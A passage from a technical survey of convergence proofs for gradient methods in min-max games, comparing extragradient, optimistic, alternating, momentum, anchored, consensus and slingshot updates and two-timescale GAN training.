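| Update | New gradients per step | Step sizes that converge on xy | Distance after 100 steps with h = 0.1, starting from 1 |
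|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | none | 1.64 |
| Extragradient | 2 | below 1 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic GDA | 1 | below 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Proximal point | must solve an equation | any | 0.61 |

The last three results agree so closely because the proximal point factor, 1/(1 + h²), expands to 1 − h² + h⁴ − h⁶ + ⋯, and extragradient reproduces the first three terms exactly.

*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) extended the comparison to general smooth functions. As the step size h shrinks, the difference between an extragradient or optimistic step and a proximal point step becomes negligible relative to h². For plain GDA, the difference is of order h². On bilinear games, the proximal point step's inward movement is also of order h², so GDA's error is large enough to turn it into an outward movement.

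The prediction in optimistic GDA doesn't have to be exact for this to work. Suppose that the players take a gradient step of size α and add β times the latest change in the gradient. On xy, with small steps, the squared distance changes by a factor of about

1 + α² − 2αβ

per step. With β = 0, this is the growth factor of GDA, and with β = α it is the contraction of optimistic GDA. The break-even point is β = α/2. Mokhtari and colleagues proved convergence on bilinear games for β slightly below α.

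### How fast the average converges

In the earlier proof for averages, an error of up to h²G² per step limited plain GDA to a rate of 1/√T. Extragradient removes this error. For any comparison point u, expanding the squared distance after one step gives

‖z⁺ − u‖² = ‖z − u‖² + 2h v(z̃)·(z̃ − u) + h²‖v(z̃) − v(z)‖² − h²‖v(z)‖².

The last two terms take the place of GDA's error. The trial point is h‖v(z)‖ away from z, so if the gradient is L-smooth, the velocity changes by at most Lh‖v(z)‖ between them. Together, the two terms are therefore at most

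−h²(1 − h²L²)‖v(z)‖²,

which is never positive if h is at most 1/L.

From here the argument is the same as for GDA, except that adding up T steps leaves only the initial distance. If D is the largest distance from the starting point to any allowed deviation, the duality gap of the average trial point is at most

D²/(2hT).

The step size can now stay constant, so the rate is 1/T. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) recounts that Nemirovski proved this rate in 2004 for "mirror-prox", a family of methods that includes extragradient. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves it for optimistic GDA too, by treating both methods as the proximal point method with a small error. Nemirovski also showed that no method that uses only gradients can improve on 1/T for convex-concave problems in general.

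### How fast the last iterate converges

Daskalakis and colleagues proved the first theorem for optimistic GDA in unconstrained bilinear games x'Ay, measuring the error by the squared gradient norm. For a small constant step h, the last iterate ends up within a distance proportional to √h of the solutions, in a norm that A defines. A smaller step gives a smaller neighbourhood, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players reach a solution. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that the last iterate converges to the solution exponentially fast when A is square and has full rank. The step is fixed, so its size doesn't need to depend on the accuracy wanted.

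Mokhtari and colleagues then proved that both methods converge exponentially by treating them as approximations of the proximal point method. On a full-rank bilinear game, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. The largest singular value limits the step size h, and in the pair of coordinates with the smallest singular value σ, the squared distance to the solution then shrinks by a fraction of only about h²σ² per step.

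They also covered strongly convex-strongly concave games. For extragradient and optimistic GDA, the number of steps grows like L/μ, compared with (L/μ)² for plain GDA. The difference can be enormous when rotation dominates. On the earlier example with curvature m = 0.01, extragradient with h = 0.7 halves the distance in five steps, compared with about 13,900 for GDA. (The improvement is smaller in games where some variables barely interact, since extragradient then behaves much like gradient descent.)

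General convex-concave games took longer. Korpelevich had already shown that the last iterate of extragradient converges, but the proof gave no rate. Part of the answer follows from the expansion in the previous subsection. If u is a saddle point, the term with v(z̃) can't be positive, so each step reduces the squared distance to the saddle point by at least

h²(1 − h²L²)‖v(z)‖².

On xy with L = 1, this is exactly the reduction h² − h⁴ that we calculated directly. The reductions can't add up to more than the initial squared distance, which we now call D². After T steps, at least one iterate must therefore have had a squared gradient norm of at most

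D²/(h²(1 − h²L²)T).

This is a best-iterate guarantee. To turn it into a last-iterate guarantee, one has to show that the gradient doesn't grow again afterwards.

Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, gave the first such proof for extragradient. They assumed that the second derivatives of f also change smoothly, and used this to show that the gradient norm can increase only slightly from one step to the next. They believed that the extra assumption was necessary. It turned out not to be. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that the gradient norm never increases if h is at most 1/(√2 L), with no assumption on the second derivatives. At the largest step that their theorem allows, the last iterate satisfies

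squared gradient norm ≤ 4L²D²/(T + 1).

The researchers used a computer to find the proof. They had a solver search all convex-concave games with a given L for the one in which a single extragradient step increases the gradient norm most. The largest increase was always numerically close to zero. The solver also returned weights that showed which basic inequalities to combine. Only three weights were significant, and rounding them to simple values gave a proof that can be checked by hand.

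With constraints, the gradient may not be zero at the solution. For example, if a player minimizes x over the interval from 0 to 1, the solution is 0, but the gradient there is 1. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, therefore measured error with the "tangent residual", which ignores the part of the gradient that only pushes against the constraints. They proved that it shrinks like 1/√T for the last iterate of both methods under any convex constraints, which matches the 1/T rate for the squared gradient norm, and that the duality gap also shrinks like 1/√T. For extragradient, the tangent residual never increases. Their original proof of this used an identity between polynomials of degree eight in 27 variables, which they also found by computer and later simplified. The theorem also covers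 problems without constraints, so it settles the case of optimistic GDA that Gorbunov and colleagues had left open.

### Why the last iterate can be slower than the average

For the duality gap, the last iterate converges at a rate of 1/√T, slower than the average's 1/T. Golowich and colleagues proved that 1/√T is the best possible last-iterate rate for extragradient and for related methods that repeat the same update at every step, such as versions with several trial steps. Decreasing the step size during an extragradient run doesn't improve the rate.

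The hard cases are bilinear games with very weak interaction, such as f(x, y) = sxy with a small positive s. Starting at distance 1 from the origin, extragradient with step size h multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − h²s² per step, so the players hardly move inwards until they have taken around 1/(hs)² steps. With h = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the distance after 10,000 steps is still 0.61, and the gradient norm is 0.061. With s = 0.01, the distance is still 0.61 after a million steps, and the gradient norm is 0.0061. In the worst case, a hundred times as many steps reduce the gradient norm only tenfold.

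The average does better because most of the movement around the origin cancels out. Each update adds h times the velocity at the trial point, and the velocity is linear in z in this game. The velocity at the average trial point is therefore

(z_T − z₀)/(hT).

In the 10,000-step example, its norm is at most 0.002.

The slow rate applies when the game can be chosen based on the number of steps. For any fixed s, the last iterate converges exponentially and eventually overtakes the average. Whether that happens within a practical number of steps depends on how weakly the players interact.

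### Gradient noise

The theorems so far assume exact gradients, which GAN training doesn't have. To see the effect on xy, add an independent random error to every gradient, with mean zero and mean squared length σ². If E is the expected squared distance from the origin, one extragradient step changes it to

(1 − h² + h⁴)E + h²(1 + h²)σ².

The contraction and the noise are both proportional to h² when h is small, so they balance when E is close to σ², regardless of the step size. In ordinary minimization of a strongly convex function, by contrast, the contraction is proportional to h, so a smaller step reduces the final error.

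Decreasing the steps over time doesn't help on xy either. For h up to 1, the new value of E is at least

(1 − h²)E + h²σ²,

which is a weighted average of the old value and σ². Larger steps never reduce E. No schedule can therefore bring E below the smaller of its starting value and σ².

Larger batches reduce σ², which shrinks the region in which the players wander. This fits the finding by Daskalakis and colleagues that optimistic GDA remained stable with noisy gradients as long as the batches were reasonably large. They used a toy GAN whose generator only had to learn the mean of a Gaussian distribution, which makes the game bilinear.

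On xy, a larger trial step also helps. If the trial step has fixed size a and the update has much smaller size b, the contraction is about 2ab while the noise is proportional to b², so reducing b reduces the final error. However, even with exact gradients, Gorbunov and colleagues found numerically that the gradient norm can increase from one step to the next when the update step is at most half the trial step, so their last-iterate proof no longer applies.

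Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, keep the steps equal and change the problem instead. They add

(τ/2)‖x‖² − (τ/2)‖y‖²

to f and run ordinary stochastic extragradient or optimistic GDA on the result. The extra terms make the problem strongly convex-strongly concave, so the contraction per step is now of order hτ. The noise is still of order h², and smaller steps once again reduce the final error. (Anchoring, which pulls the players towards a reference point, is similar but changes the update, not the objective.)

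The drawback is that a positive τ moves the solution. For f(x, y) = (x − 1)(y − 1), the saddle point is (1, 1), but with τ = 0.1 it moves to about (1.09, 0.89). A larger τ controls the noise better but moves the solution farther, so τ has to shrink as the run gets longer.

For both methods, if the number of steps T is known in advance, setting τ = T^(−1/4) and suitably reducing the step size makes the expected duality gap of the last iterate shrink like T^(−1/4). The theorem requires a smooth convex-concave f and unbiased gradients whose noise has bounded variance. In unbounded problems, the gap covers only deviations within a bounded region around the solution. If T isn't known, τ must decrease during the run, and the rate drops to T^(−1/5). Without constraints, the extragradient version still achieves T^(−1/4) when T is unknown, measured by the gradient norm.

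These last-iterate rates are slow. Halving the error takes 16 times as many steps at T^(−1/4) and 32 times as many at T^(−1/5). At the previous best rate under comparable assumptions, about T^(−1/7), it took 128 times as many. The average iterate needs only four times as many, since its rate under noise is 1/√T. For unconstrained problems, the last iterate can reach a faster rate of T^(−1/3), but this requires stronger access to the gradients, such as several samples per query. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee in convex-concave problems with noisy gradients, and the last-iterate results matter mainly where an average isn't useful.

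### Games over probabilities

When players choose probabilities for a list of actions, the most popular optimistic method is optimistic multiplicative weights. It is ordinary multiplicative weights, except that each player's running totals count the latest loss a second time, as a prediction of the next one. Its regret guarantees are better than those of optimistic GDA because they grow only logarithmically with the number of actions. Many researchers expected its last iterate to converge about as fast.

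It doesn't. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, constructed games with two actions per player in which the duality gap is still a constant after 1/δ rounds, where δ can be as small as we like. The row player's losses are

[ ½ + δ  ½ ]
[ 0    1 ]

and the column player wants them to be high. At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses the first row with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is almost 1, and the column player mixes the columns almost equally.

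Early in the run, the column player favours the second column, so the row player learns to choose the first row almost always. The column player then gains only about δ per round by switching back to the first column, so the switch takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. During those rounds, the row player's running total in favour of the first row keeps growing. When the column player reaches the equilibrium mix, the row player can't respond until later losses have cancelled that total, which again takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. Meanwhile, the column player overshoots and ends up far from the equilibrium. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the first row's probability came so close to 1 that Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

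Optimistic GDA avoids this delay because it stores only the current probabilities. Once an action's probability reaches 1, further evidence in its favour has no effect, so later evidence has no backlog to cancel. The method's last-iterate duality gap shrinks like 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the losses. Cai and colleagues proved the same slow convergence for a running-total method with a quadratic penalty, so the entropy penalty isn't the cause.

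For any one game, however, optimistic multiplicative weights can converge exponentially fast. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved this for harmonic games, which can have more than two players, in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. In a harmonic game, the suitably weighted changes in loss from all single-player deviations sum to zero at every combination of actions. Matching pennies is an example because, whatever the coins show, one player would gain by switching and the other would lose the same amount. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, but harmonic games need not be zero-sum and can have many equilibria.

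The theorem covers optimistic and extragradient versions of follow the regularized leader, with a small constant step and several penalties, including entropy. It also requires a mild regularity condition, which two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium always satisfy. The proof resembles the one for the proximal point method. The continuous-time flow conserves an energy. An idealized update that uses the losses at the next point reduces this energy, and the practical methods stay close enough to that update to reduce it too. Without optimism, the players move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate when each player's losses are a sum of two-player interactions.

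The two results don't conflict, because the constants in the exponential rate depend on the game. The slow two-action games have interior equilibria, so they are harmonic, and the players converge exponentially in each of them. But the guarantee must become arbitrarily weak as δ approaches zero.

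## Proofs for alternation, momentum, anchoring and unusual step sizes

Extragradient and optimistic GDA change the gradient that the players follow. Other remedies still use the gradient at the current point but change the order of the moves, add a correction to each step, or use unusual step sizes. Negative momentum, anchoring and slingshot step sizes also converge on every smooth convex-concave function that has a saddle point, although some proofs cover only the best iterate.

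As before, L is the smoothness constant of f, and D is the initial distance to a saddle point. For strongly convex-strongly concave functions, μ is the curvature and κ = L/μ is the condition number, with a larger κ meaning a harder problem.

### Alternation

Alternating GDA doesn't converge on xy, where the players stay on an ellipse. If the players' own variables have some curvature, however, it can be far faster than simultaneous GDA. On the earlier example f(x, y) = (m/2)x² + xy − (m/2)y², the alternating update is

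x⁺ = (1 − hm)x − hy,  y⁺ = (1 − hm)y + hx⁺.

Each line shrinks one coordinate by the factor 1 − hm and then slides points parallel to that axis. The slide preserves area, so the whole step multiplies areas by (1 − hm)². As long as the players rotate around the origin, which for small m means h below about 2, their distance from it shrinks on average by

1 − hm

per step. For simultaneous GDA, the factor is the square root of (1 − hm)² + h². Alternation removes the h² that comes from the rotation, so the players can take much larger steps. With m = 0.01 and h = 1, alternating GDA halves the distance in about 69 steps. Simultaneous GDA needs about 13,900, even at its best step size.

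Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, proved that this advantage holds near the saddle point of any smooth strongly convex-strongly concave function. With step size 1/(2L), alternating GDA needs a number of steps that grows like κ, compared with κ² for simultaneous GDA. This matches extragradient and optimistic GDA, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on it in general. In the worst case, interaction between the players doesn't slow alternating GDA down. Zhang and colleagues also showed that both versions of GDA converge exponentially when f has strong curvature only in y, provided the interaction matrix is non-singular.

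Their main theorem is local, so it applies only once the players are close to the solution. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, proved rates that hold from any starting point. They use three condition numbers. Two of them, κ_x and κ_y, compare the largest and smallest curvature in each player's own variable. The third, κ_xy, is the strength of the interaction divided by √(μ_x μ_y), where μ_x and μ_y are the smallest curvatures. The number of steps grows like

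κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²

for simultaneous GDA, and at most like

κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y)

for alternating GDA. The first rate is exact, since Lee and colleagues also constructed a function on which no constant step sizes do better. If all three numbers are about κ, the rates become κ² and κ^1.5. It is unclear whether alternating GDA achieves the local rate of κ from every starting point. Lee and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, and that some non-quadratic function requires more steps.

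They also extended alternation to a method that converges on xy. In alternating GDA, y responds to the new point x⁺. Suppose that y instead responds to a point further along the same line,

x̃ = x + θ(x⁺ − x).

Setting θ = 0 gives simultaneous GDA, and θ = 1 gives alternating GDA. For the objective xy, one step multiplies areas by 1 + (1 − θ)h², which is 1 + h² for simultaneous GDA, 1 for alternating GDA and 1 − h² for θ = 2. Extrapolating past the other player's new position, as θ = 2 does, therefore turns alternating GDA's bounded orbit into an inward spiral.

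Alternating-extrapolation GDA (Alex-GDA), the general version, lets both players extrapolate. It converges exponentially on bilinear games for suitable step sizes if and only if the two extrapolation factors add up to more than 2. When both factors exceed 1, the number of steps on strongly convex-strongly concave functions grows like κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy. Extragradient can't converge at a faster rate, and it computes twice as many gradients per step.

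The differences are large in practice, at least on quadratic games. Lee and colleagues tested the methods on random games with 100 variables per player. In one set, with μ = 0.01 and the largest curvature and largest interaction both equal to 1, simultaneous GDA needed about 104,000 gradient computations to reach the target accuracy. Alternating GDA needed 568, extragradient 309, optimistic GDA 281 and Alex-GDA 139.

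For games over probabilities, the evidence for alternation concerns the average iterate. Nan and colleagues call alternation a critical trick behind the practical speed of methods for solving very large games. They proved a 1/T rate for games with an interior equilibrium. All earlier proofs of that rate for two-player zero-sum games relied on some form of optimism.

### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a multiple β of the latest movement to each step. If x₋ is the previous value of x, the minimizing player's update is

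x⁺ = x − h ∂f/∂x + β(x − x₋),

and the maximizing player does the same with an ascent step. In ordinary minimization, β is usually positive, often about 0.9. Successive steps tend to point in similar directions, so repeating part of the last one speeds up progress.

On xy, the direction of movement turns at every step. The latest movement points along an old tangent to the circle, and repeating it carries the players further out. With simultaneous updates and a small enough h, the squared distance from the origin changes by a factor of about

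1 + h²(1 + β)/(1 − β)³

per step. Without momentum, this is GDA's growth factor, 1 + h². With β = 0.9, the growth term is 1,900 times as large. With β = −1/2, it is only about 0.15 times as large, because each player takes back half of the previous movement. But it stays positive for every β above −1, so momentum can't make simultaneous GDA converge on xy.

With alternating updates, the factor is about

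1 + 2βh²/(1 − β)³.

The players now spiral outwards if β is positive, stay on an ellipse if it is zero, and spiral inwards if it is slightly negative. They spiral inwards fastest at β = −1/2, where the squared distance shrinks by a fraction of about 0.30h² per step. With h = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.86 of its initial value, compared with 0.61 for optimistic GDA, which uses the same number of gradients.

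Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, discovered this effect and compared it to friction, which damps oscillations. They proved that in bilinear games with alternating updates, the last iterate converges exponentially if one player uses β = −1/2, the other uses no momentum, and h is at most 1 divided by the largest singular value. As with extragradient, the number of steps needed scales as the square of the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. The paper also shows that a little negative momentum can speed up local convergence in other games when rotation is strong.

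These proofs study linear updates, and success there doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. In ordinary minimization, the classic form of momentum speeds up gradient descent on convex quadratics but not on smooth convex functions in general. Whether negative momentum converges on all smooth convex-concave functions remained open until Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, proved that it does. With alternating updates, β = −1/2 for both players and step size 1/(5L), the average of the squared gradient norms over T steps is at most

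300L²D²/T.

At least one iterate must be as good as this average, so the theorem gives a best-iterate guarantee. Stopping at a random step achieves the same bound in expectation. The theorem doesn't cover the last iterate.

The proof uses a quantity that combines the players' distance from the saddle point, the current gradient and the latest movement. When f is rescaled so that L = 1, this quantity starts at no more than 300D² and never becomes negative. Each full step reduces it by at least the squared gradient norm, so the squared gradient norms sum to at most 300D² over the whole run.

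The hard part was finding the right combination of inequalities. Shugart and colleagues used a numerical solver to search for a proof built from 72 basic inequalities, then turned the output into an exact argument that uses nine of them. While standard proofs use a single property that treats x and y alike, this one uses convexity in x and concavity in y separately. It also applies these properties at points the players never visit, such as the old x paired with the new y.

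The same step size and momentum reach the optimal rate on strongly convex-strongly concave functions, where the number of steps grows like κ. An earlier lower bound seemed to rule this out, since it showed that negative momentum needs at least on the order of κ^1.5 steps. But that bound covers only simultaneous updates, which have to keep both rotation and ordinary curvature under control:

- To suppress the outward drift from rotation, β must be close to −1.
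- In a direction with curvature L and no interaction, the updates are stable only if h is below 2(1 + β)/L, so a β close to −1 forces small steps.

With L = 1, the best compromise is roughly h = √μ and β = √μ − 1. The contraction per step is proportional to hμ, so it is then of order μ^1.5. Alternating updates have no outward drift to suppress, so they can use a moderate β and a much larger step.

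### Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment

The players can also damp the rotation by cooperating on a second objective. Mescheder and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name consensus optimization. Let

Φ(z) = ½‖∇f(z)‖²,

which is zero at stationary points and positive everywhere else. Each player takes its usual GDA step and also moves to reduce Φ:

z⁺ = z + hv(z) − λ∇Φ(z).

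On xy, Φ is half the squared distance from the origin, so the extra term points straight at the solution. One step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − λ)² + h².

With h = λ = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.00005 of its initial value. Convergence is this fast because the inward movement is proportional to λ, whereas extragradient's is proportional to h². The extra term requires only the product of the matrix of second derivatives of f and the gradient, which automatic differentiation can compute efficiently without building the full matrix.

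The general theory is much weaker than this example suggests. According to Shugart and Altschuler, existing proofs require a start very close to the solution, a bilinear f, or strong assumptions about Φ, which even simple convex-concave functions such as log cosh x can violate. Descent on Φ alone can also stall. If f grows like |x| away from the origin, its gradient there has constant size, so Φ is flat and descent on it makes no progress. The GDA part of the update still moves the players towards the solution.

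A more serious problem is that Φ is zero at every stationary point, including those that don't solve the game. For f(x, y) = y² − x², the origin is the worst possible choice for each player. Plain GDA moves away from it, since the flow is dx/dt = 2x and dy/dt = 2y. But the gradient of Φ is (4x, 4y), so consensus optimization pulls the players into the origin if the weight on Φ is more than half the step size.

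The split of the Jacobian J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A shows where this pull comes from. By the chain rule, the correction in consensus optimization is

−λ∇Φ = λAv − λSv.

The term with A turns the velocity inwards when the players rotate, while the term with S acts against the players' own curvature even without rotation. For y² − x², A is zero, so the pull towards the bad point comes entirely from the term with S.

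Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, therefore kept only the first term. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, follows the velocity

v + λAv.

On xy, the correction points in the same direction as in consensus optimization. On y² − x², it vanishes and the players leave the origin, as they do under GDA.

Dropping S isn't quite enough if a bad stationary point also has strong rotation. For f(x, y) = −(s/2)x² + xy + (s/2)y² with s > 0, the origin is again the worst choice for both players, and GDA moves away from it at rate s. The adjustment changes this rate to s − λ, so a λ larger than s would attract the players to the origin. Balduzzi and colleagues let λ change sign, using a test that depends partly on whether the current velocity raises or lowers Φ. Near the origin, λ becomes negative and the adjustment pushes the players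 away faster.

### Anchoring

Anchoring adds a pull towards the starting point z₀:

z⁺ = z + α_t v(z) + β_t(z₀ − z).

Anchoring pulls the players back toward a point that is probably far from the solution. This pull acts like extra curvature, which offsets the outward drift of GDA. It also moves the point where the players settle, so it has to fade during the run.

On xy, the pull reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about 2β_t per step, while the drift increases it by a fraction of α_t². If both α_t² and β_t shrink like 1/t, the pull can outweigh the drift throughout. The point where the two forces on the players balance is about Dβ_t/α_t from the origin. This distance shrinks like 1/√t, and the players follow the point towards the solution.

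The fastest rates come from combining anchoring with extragradient. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems with O(1/k²) Rate on Squared Gradient Norm*, include the same pull in both halves of the step:

z̃ = z + (z₀ − z)/(t + 2) + hv(z),
z⁺ = z + (z₀ − z)/(t + 2) + hv(z̃).

The squared gradient norm of the last iterate then shrinks like 1/T², compared with 1/T for plain extragradient. Reducing the gradient norm tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many. Yoon and Ryu also proved a matching lower bound, so no method that uses only gradients can beat this rate by more than a constant factor for smooth convex-concave functions.

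Anchored GDA without the trial step needs only one gradient per step. Ryu, Yuan and Yin introduced it in 2019 and proved that the squared gradient norm at its last iterate shrinks like 1/t^(2−2p) for any p between 1/2 and 1. The rate approaches 1/t as p approaches 1/2, but their analysis doesn't cover p = 1/2.

Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, closed this gap. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof autonomously and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The new schedule is

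α_t = 1/(L√(t + c)),  β_t = c/(t + c),

for any constant c of at least 2. The last iterate's squared gradient norm then shrinks like 1/t on every smooth convex-concave function with a saddle point.

The earlier proof modelled the method as a continuous-time flow. The AI system's proof works directly with the discrete steps and has three parts.

The first part shows that the players stay within a bounded distance of the solution. In one step, GDA can increase the squared distance by a fraction of at most 1.5/(t + c), while the anchor reduces it by a fraction of c/(t + c), apart from terms that depend on the starting point. Since c is at least 2, the reduction is larger. By induction, the squared distance never exceeds 12D².

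The second part bounds how far the players move in one step by writing each movement in terms of the one before. Because f is convex-concave, the change in the gradient can add only a little to the length of the movement, and the anchor more than offsets this. The length shrinks by a fraction of at least 1.15/(t + 1 + c) per step, apart from an error of order 1/t² that comes from the changing schedule. The movement at step t is therefore at most of order 1/t.

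The third part rearranges the update to isolate the gradient:

α_t v(z_t) = (z_{t+1} − z_t) − β_t(z₀ − z_t).

The first term on the right is of order 1/t by the second part. The other term is also of order 1/t, because β_t is of order 1/t and the players stay within a bounded distance of their starting point. Dividing by α_t, which is of order 1/√t, leaves a gradient norm of order 1/√t. Squaring this gives the theorem.

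The rate can't be improved for this schedule, because on xy the players follow the balance point at a distance of about cD/√t, which makes the squared gradient norm of order 1/t. The theorem assumes exact gradients. Surina and colleagues mention stability under noise as an advantage of anchored GDA, but their result doesn't give a rate with noisy gradients.

### Slingshot step sizes

Step sizes alone can also make GDA converge, if some of them are negative. On xy, let x take a step of size h while y takes a step of size −h, which moves y in the wrong direction. Then swap the signs. The two steps together multiply the vector (x, y) by

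[ 1  h ] [ 1  −h ]    [ 1 − h²  0 ]
[ h  1 ] [ −h  1 ] = [ 0  1 − h² ]

so the distance from the origin shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − h², without any rotation. For example, with h = 0.5, players starting at (1, 0) move to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0). With the same two gradients, extragradient would have ended about 0.90 from the origin.

The first step shrinks distances along the diagonal x = y by a factor of 1 − h and stretches them along the other diagonal by a factor of 1 + h. The second step does the reverse. Together, the two steps multiply distances along each diagonal by (1 − h)(1 + h), which is below 1. Shugart and Altschuler named these schedules slingshot step sizes because the backward movement sets up a larger forward movement.

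As the earlier determinant and eigenvalue calculations for xy showed, some step sizes must be negative, the two players must use different step sizes, and the step sizes must vary over time.

In a general bilinear game, two successive slingshot steps multiply each pair of coordinates by 1 − h²σ², where σ is the pair's singular value. Gradient descent on Φ with step size h² multiplies them by the same factor, so classical results on minimizing quadratics apply. If h varies from one pair of steps to the next, using the roots of Chebyshev polynomials, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows like the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. For extragradient, optimistic GDA and negative momentum with their standard settings, it grows like the square of that ratio.

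A similar schedule works for all convex-concave quadratics. After 2T steps, the gradient norm of the last iterate is at most LD/(2T + 1), and no method that uses only gradients can guarantee a smaller value. Reaching this bound requires treating x and y differently. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves a larger lower bound for a broad class of methods that treat them alike. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor, since symmetric methods such as Yoon and Ryu's also reach a rate of 1/T in the gradient norm.

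The link with Φ isn't limited to quadratics. Suppose that both players first move up the gradient of f by h∇f(z) and then down the gradient at the new point. To first order, the new gradient is

∇f(z) + h∇²f(z)∇f(z),

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. The two movements nearly cancel and leave −h²∇²f(z)∇f(z), which equals −h²∇Φ(z). Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, where moving forwards and backwards at slightly different angles shifts the car sideways.

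Complete cancellation causes a problem for functions that aren't quadratic. If f is linear in some region, the gradient doesn't change there, so the second step exactly undoes the first. The schedule for general convex-concave functions therefore leaves some net forward movement. Before each pair of steps, the method chooses one player at random. That player takes a forward step and then rests, while the other steps backwards and then forwards. On average, the pair of steps moves the players by approximately

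(h/2)v(z) − (h²/2)∇Φ(z).

This is a step of consensus optimization, but it uses only ordinary gradients. Shugart and Altschuler proved, without relying on the approximation, that for h below 1/(3L), each pair of steps reduces the expected squared distance to the saddle point by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm. The best iterate's squared gradient norm therefore shrinks like 1/T in expectation. On strongly convex-strongly concave functions, the number of steps the last iterate needs to converge grows like κ.

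Noise is the main practical concern, because the useful movement is only what remains after two larger movements cancel. On xy, random gradient errors with mean squared length σ² keep the expected squared distance near σ² when h is small, as they do for extragradient. Shugart and Altschuler expect the method to be more sensitive to such errors in general, and they leave noisy gradients as an open problem.

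### Comparing the rates

The third column of the table gives the best proven rate for the squared gradient norm after T steps on smooth convex-concave functions, and the fourth gives the iterate to which that rate applies. The last column shows how the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows on strongly convex-strongly concave functions, where the rates apply to the last iterate.

| Method | New gradients per step | Convex-concave rate | Iterate | Strongly convex-strongly concave |
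|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | no convergence | – | κ² |
| Alternating GDA | 1 | no convergence | – | κ^1.5 (κ near the solution) |
| Alex-GDA | 1 | proved only for bilinear games | last | κ |
| Alternating GDA, momentum −1/2 | 1 | 1/T | best | κ |
| Consensus optimization | 1, plus second derivatives | no general proof | – | no general proof |
| Slingshot step sizes | 1 | 1/T | best, in expectation | κ |
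| Optimistic GDA | 1 | 1/T | last | κ |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/T | last | κ |
| Anchored GDA | 1 | 1/T | last | not covered |
| Extragradient with anchoring | 2 | 1/T² | last | not covered |

Methods with the same rate can have very different constants. The proven bound on the squared gradient norm is about 4L²D²/T for extragradient, 240L²D²/T for slingshot steps and 300L²D²/T for negative momentum. For anchored GDA with c = 2, the constant in the proof is at least 35,000. But on the objective xy, anchored GDA with the same c reaches a squared gradient norm of only about 4D²/T, so the proven bound is probably loose.

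## Proofs for training the two players at different speeds

Another approach keeps plain GDA but lets y learn much faster than x. If y stays at its best response to the current x, then x is in effect descending a single function,

g(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

At the best response, ∂f/∂y is zero, so a small change in y has no first-order effect on f, and the gradient of g equals ∂f/∂x. Gradient descent on a single function doesn't cycle when the steps are small, so this should prevent the cycling.

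Let τ be the timescale ratio, y's learning rate divided by x's. The approach requires y to have a best response that it can reach. When the payoff is xy, y has no best response unless x is zero, because y can increase the payoff without limit. No value of τ makes GDA converge in this game.

### A ratio that tends to infinity

The classic theorem for noisy updates at two speeds comes from Borkar (1997), *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*. At step n, x uses step size a(n) and y uses b(n), and a(n)/b(n) tends to zero. For example, a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = n^(−2/3) give τ = b(n)/a(n) = n^(1/3), which reaches 10 after 1,000 steps and 100 after a million. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the players can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the accumulated noise levels off.

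The argument uses two measures of time for the same run. If we measure time by the sum of y's step sizes, x moves more and more slowly and eventually looks constant. With x constant, y converges to its response, λ(x). If we instead measure time by the sum of x's step sizes, y gets close to λ(x) almost instantly, so x follows the flow it would follow if y always equaled λ(x). If that flow converges to a point x*, the pair converges to (x*, λ(x*)).

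Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, applied this theorem to GANs, usually with the discriminator as the fast player. They concluded that the weights of both networks converge with probability 1 under these assumptions:

- The gradients of both losses are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a constant times the distance moved. This excludes networks with the popular ReLU activation, which has a kink.
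- The step sizes satisfy Borkar's conditions, including a(n)/b(n) → 0.
- The gradient noise has mean zero and bounded variance.
- For every fixed generator, the discriminator's flow has a locally attracting point, which is a Lipschitz function of the generator's weights. When the discriminator responds in this way, the generator's flow also has a locally attracting point.
- The weights stay bounded.

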